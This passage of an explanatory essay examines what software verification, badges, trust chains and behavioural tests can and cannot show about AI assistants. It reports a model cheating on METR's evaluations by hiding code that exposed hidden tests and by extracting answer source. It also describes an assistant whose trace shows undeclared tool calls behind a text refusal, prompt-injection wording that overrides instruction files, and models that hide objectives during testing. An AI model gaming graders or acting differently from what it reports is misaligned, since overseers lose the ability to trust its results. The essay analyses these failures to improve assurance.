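The theorem held and both faults lay outside what the proofs cover, so this can be read as a success for verification. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, called the code one of the most memory-safe it had analysed. The blogger calls the clean result for the application code the remarkable one, which seems fair, but the theorem contributed less to it than it might appear. The fuzzers were looking for crashes and memory errors, whereas the theorem covers whether data comes back intact, and the blogger doesn't report checking that. Lean's design already prevents many memory errors in ordinary Lean code, even without a theorem. The fuzzers also found no memory errors in the archive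 parser's own code, which had no theorems.

On the other reading, people had heard that the program was verified, and it had two faults that a stranger could trigger with a tiny file. This reading matters to an operator, who installs the parser and the runtime along with the proved functions. De Moura did write that the gap between lean-zip and a fully verified software stack is real. But even the blogger, who knew Lean well enough to find the fault, described the stripped-down program as "purely the verified code" and, in the same sentence, listed ZIP archive handling, which is unverified, among its parts. We can't expect the office manager, who has only a badge to go on, to draw the boundary more accurately.

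### Fuzzing a verified compiler

An older experiment is better evidence of what proof achieves because it had a comparison group. A compiler translates a program into processor instructions, and the developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved much of its translation correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, each with a single correct meaning. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since two compilers that disagree can't both be right. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point.

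CompCert also had errors at first. Yang and colleagues found six that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, the unverified code that reads the C program before the verified part takes over. In one, a comparison between −1 and a value of 0 or 1 gave the opposite of the correct result. They found a seventh error in the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which the proof relied on. The description left out the limit on how large a number one kind of instruction can hold, and CompCert generated an instruction with a number that was too big. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would catch such cases, and it did.

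The main developer then extended the proof to cover some of the steps that had gone wrong. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. All the others had errors in the middle end, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster, and Csmith found none there in CompCert. Csmith tested the same property that the developers had proved, and it had found many errors in other compilers. The lean-zip test had neither advantage, and it used roughly 13 days of processor time if each fuzzer had one core. However, Csmith could miss errors involving text strings, floating-point numbers, recursion and other features that its test programs didn't contain. Regehr, one of its creators, later described this kind of testing as an alternative to checking the details behind CompCert's proof,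 such as whether its formal models of C and the x86 processor are right.

People who verify software for a living still test it. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, asked Gerwin Klein, who works on the verified operating-system kernel seL4, what was left to test. Klein's list includes code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that nobody has verified, speed, and how the kernel works with other software. His team also tests verified code to confirm that it does what they intended. Paulson concludes from the evidence that people don't find bugs in verified code. This is true of lean-zip and CompCert if a bug is a departure from the specification, but not of leftpad if a bug is anything that makes a user complain.

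### A false proof that Lean marked as checked

The lean-zip overflow left the theorem true. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a case in which Lean appeared to accept a false argument. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows a few lines of Lean that seem to prove a theorem which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Lean's editor put blue check marks beside them. (The theorem is true, but these lines don't prove it, and the same trick would "prove" a falsehood.)

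The trick uses a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Lean has two versions of this function: a logical definition, which proofs normally use, and compiled code, which runs faster. Trail of Bits asked for a one-byte piece starting at an enormous position, far beyond the end of the text "a truly marvelous proof". By the logical definition the piece is empty. The compiled code returned the whole text. Let e stand for the piece and s for the text. Then:

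- the logical definition gives e = "" (the empty text);
- the compiled code gives e = s;
- so "" = s, which is false, because s isn't empty.

Once a system has accepted both a statement P and its denial, it can prove any statement Q, in this case Fermat's Last Theorem. P implies "P or Q", and "P or Q" together with the denial of P implies Q.

The kernel correctly derived the theorem from a false assumption. To use the compiled result in a proof, Trail of Bits had to invoke a feature named native_decide, which adds the assumption that the compiled code gave the right answer, so the proof also relies on the compiler. Lean has a command that lists every assumption behind a theorem, and here it listed the three standard axioms of Lean's logic and a fourth entry that named native_decide. The check marks did not show this fourth assumption, but a reader who ran the command would have seen at least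 a reason to look for a problem.

Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory fault about three hours after the report and fixed the mismatch itself five days after the report. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 have the problem. Hickey's project would have been safe from this particular trick because he audits the assumptions behind each theorem and does not allow native_decide.

Independent kernels are another safeguard. In their slides, the developers list several, written by different people in different programming languages, and note that a disagreement between two of them can expose an error that neither would catch alone. This protects against a mistake in one kernel, but the problem here was an added assumption, and a second kernel that allowed it would have derived the same theorem. As with a second scanner, the new check needs to be able to fail differently from the old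 one, so a list of assumptions was more useful here than another kernel.

People can't read large proofs in practice. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Anyone who wants to rely on it has to trust the checker and read the theorem's statement and assumptions, which are both short.

### Fetzer's objection and the replies

All of these faults were, in principle, within reach of a better proof. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that something would remain however far the proofs went. He was answering a claim by Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, that one could in principle deduce every consequence of running a program from its text alone. (An earlier attack, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, had rested on the different ground that nobody reads and discusses proofs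 about programs as mathematicians do their own.)

In *Program Verification*, Fetzer (1988) distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, and people can prove things about it with certainty. A program in a computer is part of a physical system and affects what that system does. People can learn how a physical system behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty. So no proof can guarantee what a computer will do when it runs a program, and Fetzer concluded that complete reliability through program verification is "not even a theoretical possibility".

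Ten researchers protested in a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee, and pointed out that researchers had already applied verification to compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had promised one. He added that compilers, operating systems and hardware are physical systems, which no method can conclusively verify. He denied having called verification useless, but said people should not pursue it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance.

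Other critics responded to Fetzer's argument itself, and Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* reviewed the exchange in 1989. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that once a verification reaches down to the logic gates, the gap between the mathematics and the machine is too small to matter. They saw verification as a science that aims at very accurate predictions. Dobson and Randell blamed both sides. They thought that verifiers had oversold their work, and that Fetzer had confused the reasons a program works with the weaker reasons someone may have for believing that it works. They said that a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

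Barwise answered that every use of mathematics has this form. A theorem about a bridge is about a model of the bridge, and it holds for the bridge itself only as far as the model fits. No proof can establish the fit, but experience can give good reason to believe in it. He called confusing a model with the thing it models the Fallacy of Identification, and thought Fetzer's opponents were more prone to it than Fetzer was. He also thought that models of computers are better than most, because people build computers and understand them fairly well.

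Two later replies are blunter. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, argues in a few lines that if the specification is a statement that is always true, then any program running on any machine provably meets it. This refutes the bare claim that verification is impossible, but it uses a specification that requires even less than "inc returns an integer". Paulson objects that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. He doesn't think testing solves the problem either. An experienced driver can judge a car after a short drive, but a program may run perfectly and then fail on one exact combination of circumstances, much as happened with the 156-byte ZIP file after any number of ordinary ones.

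By the end, the two sides were not far apart. Fetzer wrote in a later online exchange that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, which was roughly Barwise's view. Fetzer seems to have been right about certainty, but he left open how large the remaining risk is, and the recent cases are more useful than the philosophy for judging that. The lean-zip overflow occurred because the runtime's arithmetic has a size limit that the mathematical model's lacks. No hardware malfunctioned in that case, in the CompCert tests or in the false proof of Fermat's theorem. The faults were all in software or in written descriptions of machines, where people could find and repair them.

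*The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply by the artificial intelligence pioneer John McCarthy (1989), lists what can still go wrong with a verified program. The machine, the manual that describes it, the compiler, or the proof checker can be faulty, and the specification may not be what the customer wanted. McCarthy remarked that users would be much better off if machine failure were the usual cause of problems.

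McCarthy also thought the dispute needed a distinction between what a program does and what happens as a result. His example was a program that directs landings at an airport. One specification might require the program to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program satisfies it is a purely mathematical question. Another might require the aircraft to land safely. That also depends on the sensors, the radio, the state of the aircraft and whether the pilots obey, so a proof would need a mathematical theory of all of these. Like a pilot, an assistant that reads a verified instruction file might not follow it, and nobody has a theory of language models that would let them prove it will.

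## When a property of a checked file or tool carries over to the assistant using it

An assistant can disobey a correct instruction file, just as a pilot can disobey a correct clearance. Engineers still build large systems from parts they have checked one at a time, and computer scientists have worked out when this is valid. Their method, assume-guarantee reasoning, starts from the observation that a component behaves properly only if its surroundings do. *Compositional Verification in Linear-Time Temporal Logic* (2000) traces the method to work by Misra and Chandy, Jones, and Lamport in the early 1980s.

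Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, in *Assume-Guarantee Testing*, write the basic claim as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. M is a component, P is a property and A is an assumption about M's surroundings. The claim is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also has P. For a system of two components, the simplest rule has two premises:

- ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: M₁ delivers P if its surroundings satisfy A;
- ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: M₂ satisfies A, with no assumption about its own surroundings.

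M₁ and M₂ together therefore have P, even if nobody has tested them together. Without the second premise, a perfect check of M₁ supports only the claim that the system has P if that premise is true.

Blundell and colleagues illustrate this with a communication channel in which a message must come in before one can go out. The designs of the two halves fit together, but the code for the second half breaks A. The assembled channel may still pass its first few tests because the bad order of events hasn't come up yet. Checking the second half against A exposes the fault. They also tried the method on the control software of a NASA planetary rover, where they found a component that departed from its design but happened not to break the property they were checking. A test of the whole system for that property would have missed the departure.

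If two components each rely on the other for the same protection, neither provides it. Suppose the invoice file allows any address that the mail tool accepts, relying on the tool to reject outsiders. The tool, in turn, accepts any address that the file allows, relying on the file to exclude them. Each is safe if the other blocks outsiders, and each could pass a check that assumes the other does, but together they let the assistant write to anyone.

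### The rule applied to the invoice file

Suppose the verifier has confirmed, correctly, that the invoice file tells the assistant to write only to addresses on the firm's customer list. The office manager wants something more, namely that no mail goes to an outside address. The file delivers this only if:

- the assistant has the file in its context whenever it decides where to send mail;
- it understands "customer list" as the firm does;
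- it obeys the instruction every time, even when a customer's email or another file contradicts it;
- nothing else can undo the restriction, such as a second tool that sends mail or a colleague who edits the file.

Together these conditions make up A, and the verifier checked none of them. Even the condition about context can fail, since the assistant might answer a complaint about a late parcel without loading the invoice file. The formal rule doesn't need a separate line for "nothing else can undo it", since A has to cover everything that could break P. In practice people easily forget this condition because it concerns tools and files unrelated to invoices.

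*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the assistant, treating it as the component and its sequence of tool calls as the behaviour. In one example, a policy service must supply valid authorisation (the assumption), and the assistant must then issue refunds only within the authorised limit (the guarantee). If the service supplies the wrong limit, a customer may get too much money even though the assistant kept to the limit it was given.

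The paper's supervising program, ContrAgent, checks tool calls as they happen. A single session shows only one of the many sequences of calls the assistant could produce, so a session without violations doesn't verify the assistant as a whole. Sometimes even the session itself can't be judged. For example, if the guarantee is that every request eventually gets a response, an unanswered request could still get one later, so ContrAgent leaves the verdict open.

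*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives another example, in which a recorded payment is within budget but the service charges additional fees that the record doesn't show. The paper asks which assumptions the parties accept, who takes responsibility for them and what happens if they fail. In the invoice case, nobody at the marketplace has taken responsibility for how the assistant behaves, so the manager accepted that risk when she switched off approvals, whether or not she realised it.

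More elaborate verification has the same weakness. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that cryptographic and statistical methods for verifying AI companies' claims about their systems share unexamined assumptions, which a dishonest developer could exploit.

### What 99.9% obedience amounts to

Language models follow instructions most of the time but not always, so an assistant may break a rule in a file that passed verification. Suppose the file forbids sending mail to outside addresses, and the assistant makes 200 decisions a month about where to send mail. If it has a 99.9% chance of obeying the rule each time, independently, the chance of at least one breach in a month is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. At 98% obedience, that chance rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, even though the file and its verification result are the same.

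These rates are invented, but they show how demanding the condition is. To keep the monthly chance of a breach below 1%, the assistant could break the rule in at most about one decision in 20,000. By the rule of three, a tester would need to see roughly 60,000 independent decisions without a breach to support a claim of a rate that low.

The answer also depends on whether the breaches are independent. Suppose instead that in one month out of a thousand the assistant misunderstands the file completely and breaks the rule in every decision. It still obeys 99.9% of the time on average, and the expected number of breaches is still 0.2 a month, but the chance of any breach in a given month is now 0.1%, and the rare bad month brings 200 stray messages. An obedience rate measured on ordinary mail is also a poor guide to what will happen under attack, because someone who finds a wording that overrides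 the file can use it again and again.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that safe deployment needs a probabilistic form of assume-guarantee reasoning. Another option is to make the guarantee depend less on the assistant. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, think that nobody currently understands AI components well enough to assure them directly. They recommend surrounding them with simpler guards that engineers can assure by conventional means. The whole system can then be dependable even if its designers assume very little about the AI.

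The firm's mail server could be such a guard. Suppose it blocks outside addresses but fails one time in a thousand, independently of the assistant's mistakes. Even if the assistant obeys only 98% of the time, the chance of a breach is 0.02 × 0.001 per decision, or about 0.4% a month, compared with 18% for a much more obedient assistant with no guard.

The guard provides assurance only of the property it enforces. It checks addresses, so it won't stop the assistant from sending one customer's prices to another or from using a file-sharing tool that bypasses the mail server. A guard against careless or tactless content would probably need a language model to read the messages. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this problem in cars, where a guard may need AI to perceive other vehicles. They suggest several layers of protection, with simpler or different systems guarding the AI-based guards.

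### From a file to the model that interprets it

An operator can conclude from "the instructions are safe" that "the assistant will act safely on them" only if the model does what the text asks, and nothing else that is harmful, in the situations where the operator uses it. Reading the file can't establish this. *SkillSentry* (2026) makes the same point about skill scanners, noting that a sensitive operation in a skill may be necessary for the advertised job, while a harmful one may be hidden behind a trigger or harmless-looking code.

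SkillSentry runs the same task with and without the skill, from matching starting conditions, to find out what the skill causes. It also plants decoys (a fake credential would be one), but it counts a violation only when the skill causes a completed effect outside what it advertises, so touching a decoy isn't enough. For the invoice file, a tester could run the same late-payment case with and without the file and compare where the mail goes. The result would apply only to that model and that case, since a different model might read the file differently.

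*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) measured how often suspicious-looking skills turn out to be malicious. The researchers collected 98,380 skills and used static analysis to select 4,287 candidates, which they monitored in a sandbox. Of these, 762 triggered at least one warning sign, and the researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 3.7% of the candidates and 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, such as credential managers and security testing programs. A smaller number contained dormant or incomplete code that did nothing malicious during monitoring.

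So a suspicious file is weak evidence of harmful behaviour. A badge depends on the opposite inference, from a clean-looking file to harmless behaviour, which these figures don't test because only the candidates went through behavioural verification. Running a skill can also miss dormant code, since the sandbox may not contain whatever would trigger it.

### From a safe tool to safe use of it

Suppose someone proves that an assistant's mail tool delivers every message, unaltered, to exactly the address it is given. If the assistant decides to send the client list to a stranger, the tool will deliver it correctly. The tool's reliability carries over to the assistant only if the assistant uses the tool for the right purpose, with the right inputs and at the right time, and testing the tool alone cannot establish that.

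Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a general form of the problem as "safe components, unsafe assembly". A model may refuse harmful requests in an ordinary chat but contribute to harm when software lets it chain many tool calls together over a long task. Conversely, strong controls elsewhere in a system may keep the risk from a model with worrying tendencies low, so a failed component check doesn't always mean the whole system is unsafe. An auditor can be right about a part and still make what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which is treating that part as if it were enough to judge the whole.

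They argue from how these systems work and give no rate for such failures. Bloomfield and Rushby write that complex systems often fail because components that work as required interact in ways nobody expected. They cite examples from older technologies of such failures, alone or combined with a component fault, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the crash of Air France flight 447 and the banking collapse of 2008. They add that people often draw the boundary of a system too narrowly. A mail tool's tester draws it around the tool, but the office manager's system includes her customers.

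### From a verified identity to good conduct

A credential can show who made an assistant or who is running it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding and compares it to registering a car to its owner with a licence plate. The paper treats certification, which concerns an assistant's properties and behaviour, as a separate function. Identity binding helps people hold someone responsible after something goes wrong, which may also discourage misuse. But an operator who infers from it that the assistant will behave well is assuming that this particular party's assistants behave well, and the credential is not evidence of that.

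A good record for one assistant may not apply to another with the same name. Chan and colleagues distinguish an agent from an agent instance, which has its own user, history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same model can behave differently and may deserve different treatment.

Browser padlocks once caused this kind of confusion. Online banks used to tell customers to look for a padlock as a sign of a secure connection. Jøsang (2007) points out in *Trust and Reputation Systems* that browsers also showed the padlock on fraudulent sites that imitated banks. The connection to such a site was encrypted, but the customer could be sending a password to a thief. Jøsang doesn't measure how many customers the padlock misled.

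Permission, like identity, is poor evidence of how an assistant will behave. Gorlla (2026), in *Identity is not enough*, slides for a telecommunications standards workshop, notes that an agent can be "verified, authorized, and still wrong". A system can check identity and permissions once, before the assistant starts work, but someone has to check conduct on every output. Gorlla's evidence is one anecdote about an AI error at an insurer that created more than $1 million in exposure. He works for a company in this market and gives no source for the story, so it is only an illustration. His more useful point is that "approved" means nothing unless people can find out which policy the checker used.

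### When the text refuses and the trace shows otherwise

Assistants increasingly rely on written declarations when they pass work to each other. Under the open standard Agent2Agent, each assistant has an "agent card" that lists what it can do. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests whether an assistant's behaviour matches its card.

AgentTrust generates three types of request from the card. For an assistant that looks up current weather, a request within the declared scope might be for the weather in Paris, and one outside it might be to schedule a meeting. A near-miss request might ask how much snow fell in Boston last winter, which sounds like a weather question but isn't about current conditions. A language model then rates the assistant's written answer from 0 to 1. If the operator has access to the trace, the record of what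 the assistant did, AgentTrust also checks which tools the assistant called.

An assistant's reply and its trace can show different things. In Red Hat's example, someone asks the weather assistant for something unrelated, and it replies that it can help only with weather. The trace shows that the assistant called tools missing from its card before it wrote the reply, but an operator who reads only the text would see a perfect refusal. The office manager's approval step has this weakness, since she sees the drafts but not the files that the assistant opened while writing them.

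AgentTrust detects two other mismatches. The assistant may use its weather tool for an out-of-scope question, such as one about hiking trails, or it may answer a question about today's weather in Tokyo from what the model learned in training instead of looking it up. Red Hat halves the score when the assistant uses a declared tool for an out-of-scope request. It gives zero for using an undeclared tool, or for answering without a tool when one was needed. One call to an undeclared tool in any test also reduces the assistant's overall trust score to zero, so a serious failure is still visible when the average would otherwise be 96.

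AgentTrust builds its baseline of normal tools from the calls the assistant makes while answering in-scope questions. If the assistant always calls an undeclared tool for these questions, that tool becomes part of the baseline, and AgentTrust relies on a language model judge to flag that it doesn't match any declared skill. Red Hat acknowledges that this judge may share the assistant's weaknesses, and that the baseline is harder to build for assistants with dozens of tools, because the tests may never trigger some legitimate ones. The tests cover single exchanges, so they wouldn't catch an assistant that goes wrong only after many exchanges.

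The weather cases are illustrations. Red Hat states that violations cluster around near-miss questions but publishes no rates, so we don't know how often refusals and traces disagree in practice. Its one figure for malicious skills, 12% on the OpenClaw marketplace, concerns the files and is close to Koi Research's earlier count. The trace is nevertheless better evidence than the card or the reply, because it records what the assistant did. (Testing the whole assistant has difficulties of its own.)

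### From the checked version to the current one

A hash can show that the invoice file hasn't changed since the check, but to rely on an old result, an operator also needs to know that the file's surroundings are the same. The assistant's supplier might replace the model overnight, and the file's hash would still match. If obedience then drops from 99.9% to 98%, the monthly chance of a breach rises from 18% to 98%.

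Other changes can have the same effect without a new model. The firm might add a calendar tool that sends invitations to any address. The manager might let the assistant read a shared folder that contains salary records, or install a complaints file with an instruction to copy in an outside mediator. Each change could be harmless on its own. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and list system prompts, filters, memory, tool access and sources of retrieved information among the things that can change a system's behaviour while the model stays the same. The tested system may also have differed from the one in use from the start, if the auditor examined a trial configuration that the company never deployed.

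They warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that certificates last only as long as their assumptions hold. A certificate would list the model version, the safety configuration, how the company deploys the system, and the changes that require a new review. It could have a fixed validity period, or it could be "live", meaning a material change triggers a warning or a downgrade until someone has reviewed the change.

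The proposals for auditing the companies that build the most advanced AI suggest matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change, without setting a length for the validity period. Auditors might examine slow-moving matters such as a company's safety culture once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated tools to monitor configurations continuously. The same reasoning applies to a small firm's assistant.

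A fixed period is easy to understand but only loosely related to the risk. A one-year badge would stay valid if the model changed on the second day, and would expire after a year even if nothing had changed. Live certification fits the problem better but requires someone to notice changes and decide which ones matter. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new review, and that small changes in behaviour may be hard to detect. They also rightly caution auditors against overreacting, since operators would probably learn to ignore suspensions if every minor update caused one.

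### Why trust does not simply pass along a chain

When the manager's colleague hears that the file is "verified", he depends on her, she depends on the marketplace, and the marketplace depends on its scanner. If trust were transitive, he could trust the scanner's result because each party in the chain trusts the next. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, a paper for a 1996 workshop, argue that it isn't. If it were, anyone you trust could, without your consent, add to the things you trust, and you would lose control of your own risks.

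*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an everyday example. Alice asks Bob to recommend a garage, and he recommends Carol, who has always given him excellent service. Carol is attracted to Bob and treats him better than her other customers. Bob's trust in Carol is justified and he is honest with Alice, but Alice still gets a worse deal than he does.

He also defines "A trusts B about X" to mean that if A believes B says X, then A believes X. He then constructs a plausible but flawed proof that trust is transitive. Suppose A trusts B, B trusts C, and C tells A that X is true. A reasons that B would believe X if B knew what C had said, and since A trusts B's judgement, A should believe X too. The proof never requires B to be honest, which suggests an error. It wrongly assumes that C's words would mean the same to B as they do to A.

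In Christianson's counterexample, Carol keeps a backup of Bob's secret key and gives Alice a message for him that appears to contain the key. Bob knows that this message means Carol has destroyed the backup. Alice doesn't know their arrangement and takes the message literally. Something similar can happen with the office manager's badge, though nobody sets out to deceive her. The marketplace's engineers may read "passed" as "our scanner found nothing it looks for in this version", while she reads it as "safe to use".

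Security engineers often treat trust as transitive. According to *Transitive Trust*, an undated slide, A trusts C whenever A trusts B and B trusts C, often without knowing it, and a network of such relationships is only as secure as its weakest link. This seems to contradict Christianson, but the slide is mostly about exposure to harm, which he would call reliance. He agrees that if Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. The colleague is exposed to the scanner's mistakes as soon as he uses the file, but using it doesn't automatically give him a good reason to accept that exposure.

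### When a recommendation does justify trust

Jøsang sets out conditions under which trust can pass from one person to another. He separates functional trust, which is trust in someone to do a job, from referral trust, which is trust in someone to recommend others for it. Alice may trust Bob's advice about mechanics without wanting him to touch her car. In a valid chain, every step is referral trust except the last, which is functional trust. Each recommender must also be trusted to recommend people for the job at the end of the chain. Alice may trust Bob to babysit, and Bob may trust Eric to fix his car, but this gives Alice no reason to trust Eric with either job.

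The badge can satisfy these conditions for a narrow claim. The manager trusts the marketplace to report scan results, and the marketplace trusts its scanner to detect known malware. She can therefore have some trust that the file contains none, though no more than the marketplace is entitled to. The chain lacks a last step for the claim that the assistant will send mail only to customers, because nobody in it has experience of her assistant doing that job. In trust transference, the manager assumes that step without evidence.

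The garage example suggests that Jøsang's conditions aren't quite enough. Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage and Bob trusts Carol to service cars, so the chain appears valid, but Carol treats Alice and Bob differently. The conditions could exclude this case if Bob's trust in Carol covered only his own car, but they would then exclude almost every recommendation, since people generally know only how a garage has treated them. A more practical condition is that the recommender's situation resembles yours in whatever affects the result.

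Suppose a friend at another firm recommends the manager's assistant because it has sent no stray mail in a year. This is good evidence if the friend uses the same model, tools and permissions and receives similar mail. But if she approves every message before it goes out, her clean record is partly due to her own checking, and the office manager has switched that check off. Jøsang also advises people to base recommendations on first-hand experience, because otherwise people can repeat the same evidence until it seems like more. If ten colleagues call the file "verified" only because they saw the badge, they provide no further evidence that it is safe.

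Someone who receives a recommendation needs much less trust if they can check it. In another of Christianson's examples, Bob relies on Carol to test Alice's software, then issues a security certificate for it. The tests are public, so Alice can repeat them if she has the skill, or ask someone she trusts to do it. The office manager can't repeat a year of someone else's experience, but she can check some simple claims. If the firm's IT supplier tells her that the mail server refuses outside addresses, she can try sending a message from the assistant's account to her private address and see whether it arrives.

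## What passing a behavioural test shows about the assistant itself

The office manager could also test the assistant directly. She could send it invented customer emails, some ordinary and some with hostile instructions buried in them, and see what it does. The result would be evidence about the assistant and not only about a file it reads. How much she learns depends on the kind of claim she wants to support:

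- a capability claim: the assistant can do X;
- a rate claim: it does X in a measured share of cases under stated conditions;
- an absence claim: it has no disposition to do Y.

One success without help or luck, such as untangling a disputed invoice, is enough to show that the assistant can do a task. Estimating how often it succeeds takes a sample of cases like those it will meet, with a margin of error from the rule of three or a similar bound. A claim that the assistant lacks some disposition also covers situations that nobody has tried. If one unusual wording reliably makes it send out the client list, it has a disposition to leak, and a thousand clean tests without that wording won't reveal it.

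A failed test, by contrast, can disprove the claim that an assistant never does something, such as leaking a list. But botching one invoice doesn't show that it can't prepare invoices, because it might have succeeded with a clearer request.

### When cheating earns a pass

Even a capability claim depends on the success being genuine. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at software tasks (METR, 2026). METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means the time a person would need for the task, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

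GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

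| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Counting a cheat as a failure underrates the model if it could have solved the task without cheating, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

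The estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty, and running the same tests again would not settle which is right. A pass shows that the model got the grader to accept its work, but it isn't evidence of skill until someone has checked how. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. Similarly, a small firm's assistant that has to reduce the number of overdue invoices could mark them all as paid.

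### Tests that fail good work and pass bad work

Graders also give wrong results when nobody cheats. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems taken from real bug reports in open-source software. A model receives the report and the code, writes a patch, and passes if the patch satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI, which had curated the set, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's explanation, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

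In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the problem didn't specify. One set of tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the problem didn't describe. For example, one problem described a single fault in a function, but its tests covered three faults.

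About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier been confident that the share was between 5% and 10%. If no honest solver could pass those 82, an honest score could not exceed about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

The scores also contained errors in the models' favour. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the problems or their solutions, presumably from training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem didn't specify, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

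Errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave a score that looks accurate. If a test passes 90% of correct work and 40% of incorrect work, an assistant that is right 80% of the time also scores 80%. One that is right half the time scores 65%, so the test shows a 15-point gap between the two assistants when the real gap is 30 points.

OpenAI audited problems that its model tended to fail, so the audit was unlikely to reveal tests that are too easy to pass. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They were not told who had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR scaled the AI results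 to this baseline. After scaling, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the score from the tests, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

Some of these patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, so they were false passes. Others only had poor style, which the tests weren't meant to check. METR adds that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

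METR also had maintainers review some patches that failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for only 1 of 27 problems. OpenAI's 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. With only 27 problems, METR's result is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

Replacing the test did not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. As with the earlier test, some flaws caused correct solutions to fail and others let incorrect ones pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem human reviewers named most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

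### Why a clean record is weak evidence of absence

Capability and rate claims can still be supported despite these problems, because people can repair a grader and rerun the test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that absence claims have a deeper problem. They call a safety claim fragile, though it may still be true, if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

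They accept that behavioural testing is often adequate for properties that testers can break down into measurable parts, such as bias between groups, robustness to specified inputs or a narrow limit on capability. Their example of good practice is Singapore's AI Verify toolkit, which is mostly limited to such properties. They object to using behavioural tests to claim that a model has no hidden objectives or won't deceive people. They argue that a model that hides an objective or a tendency to deceive during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it.

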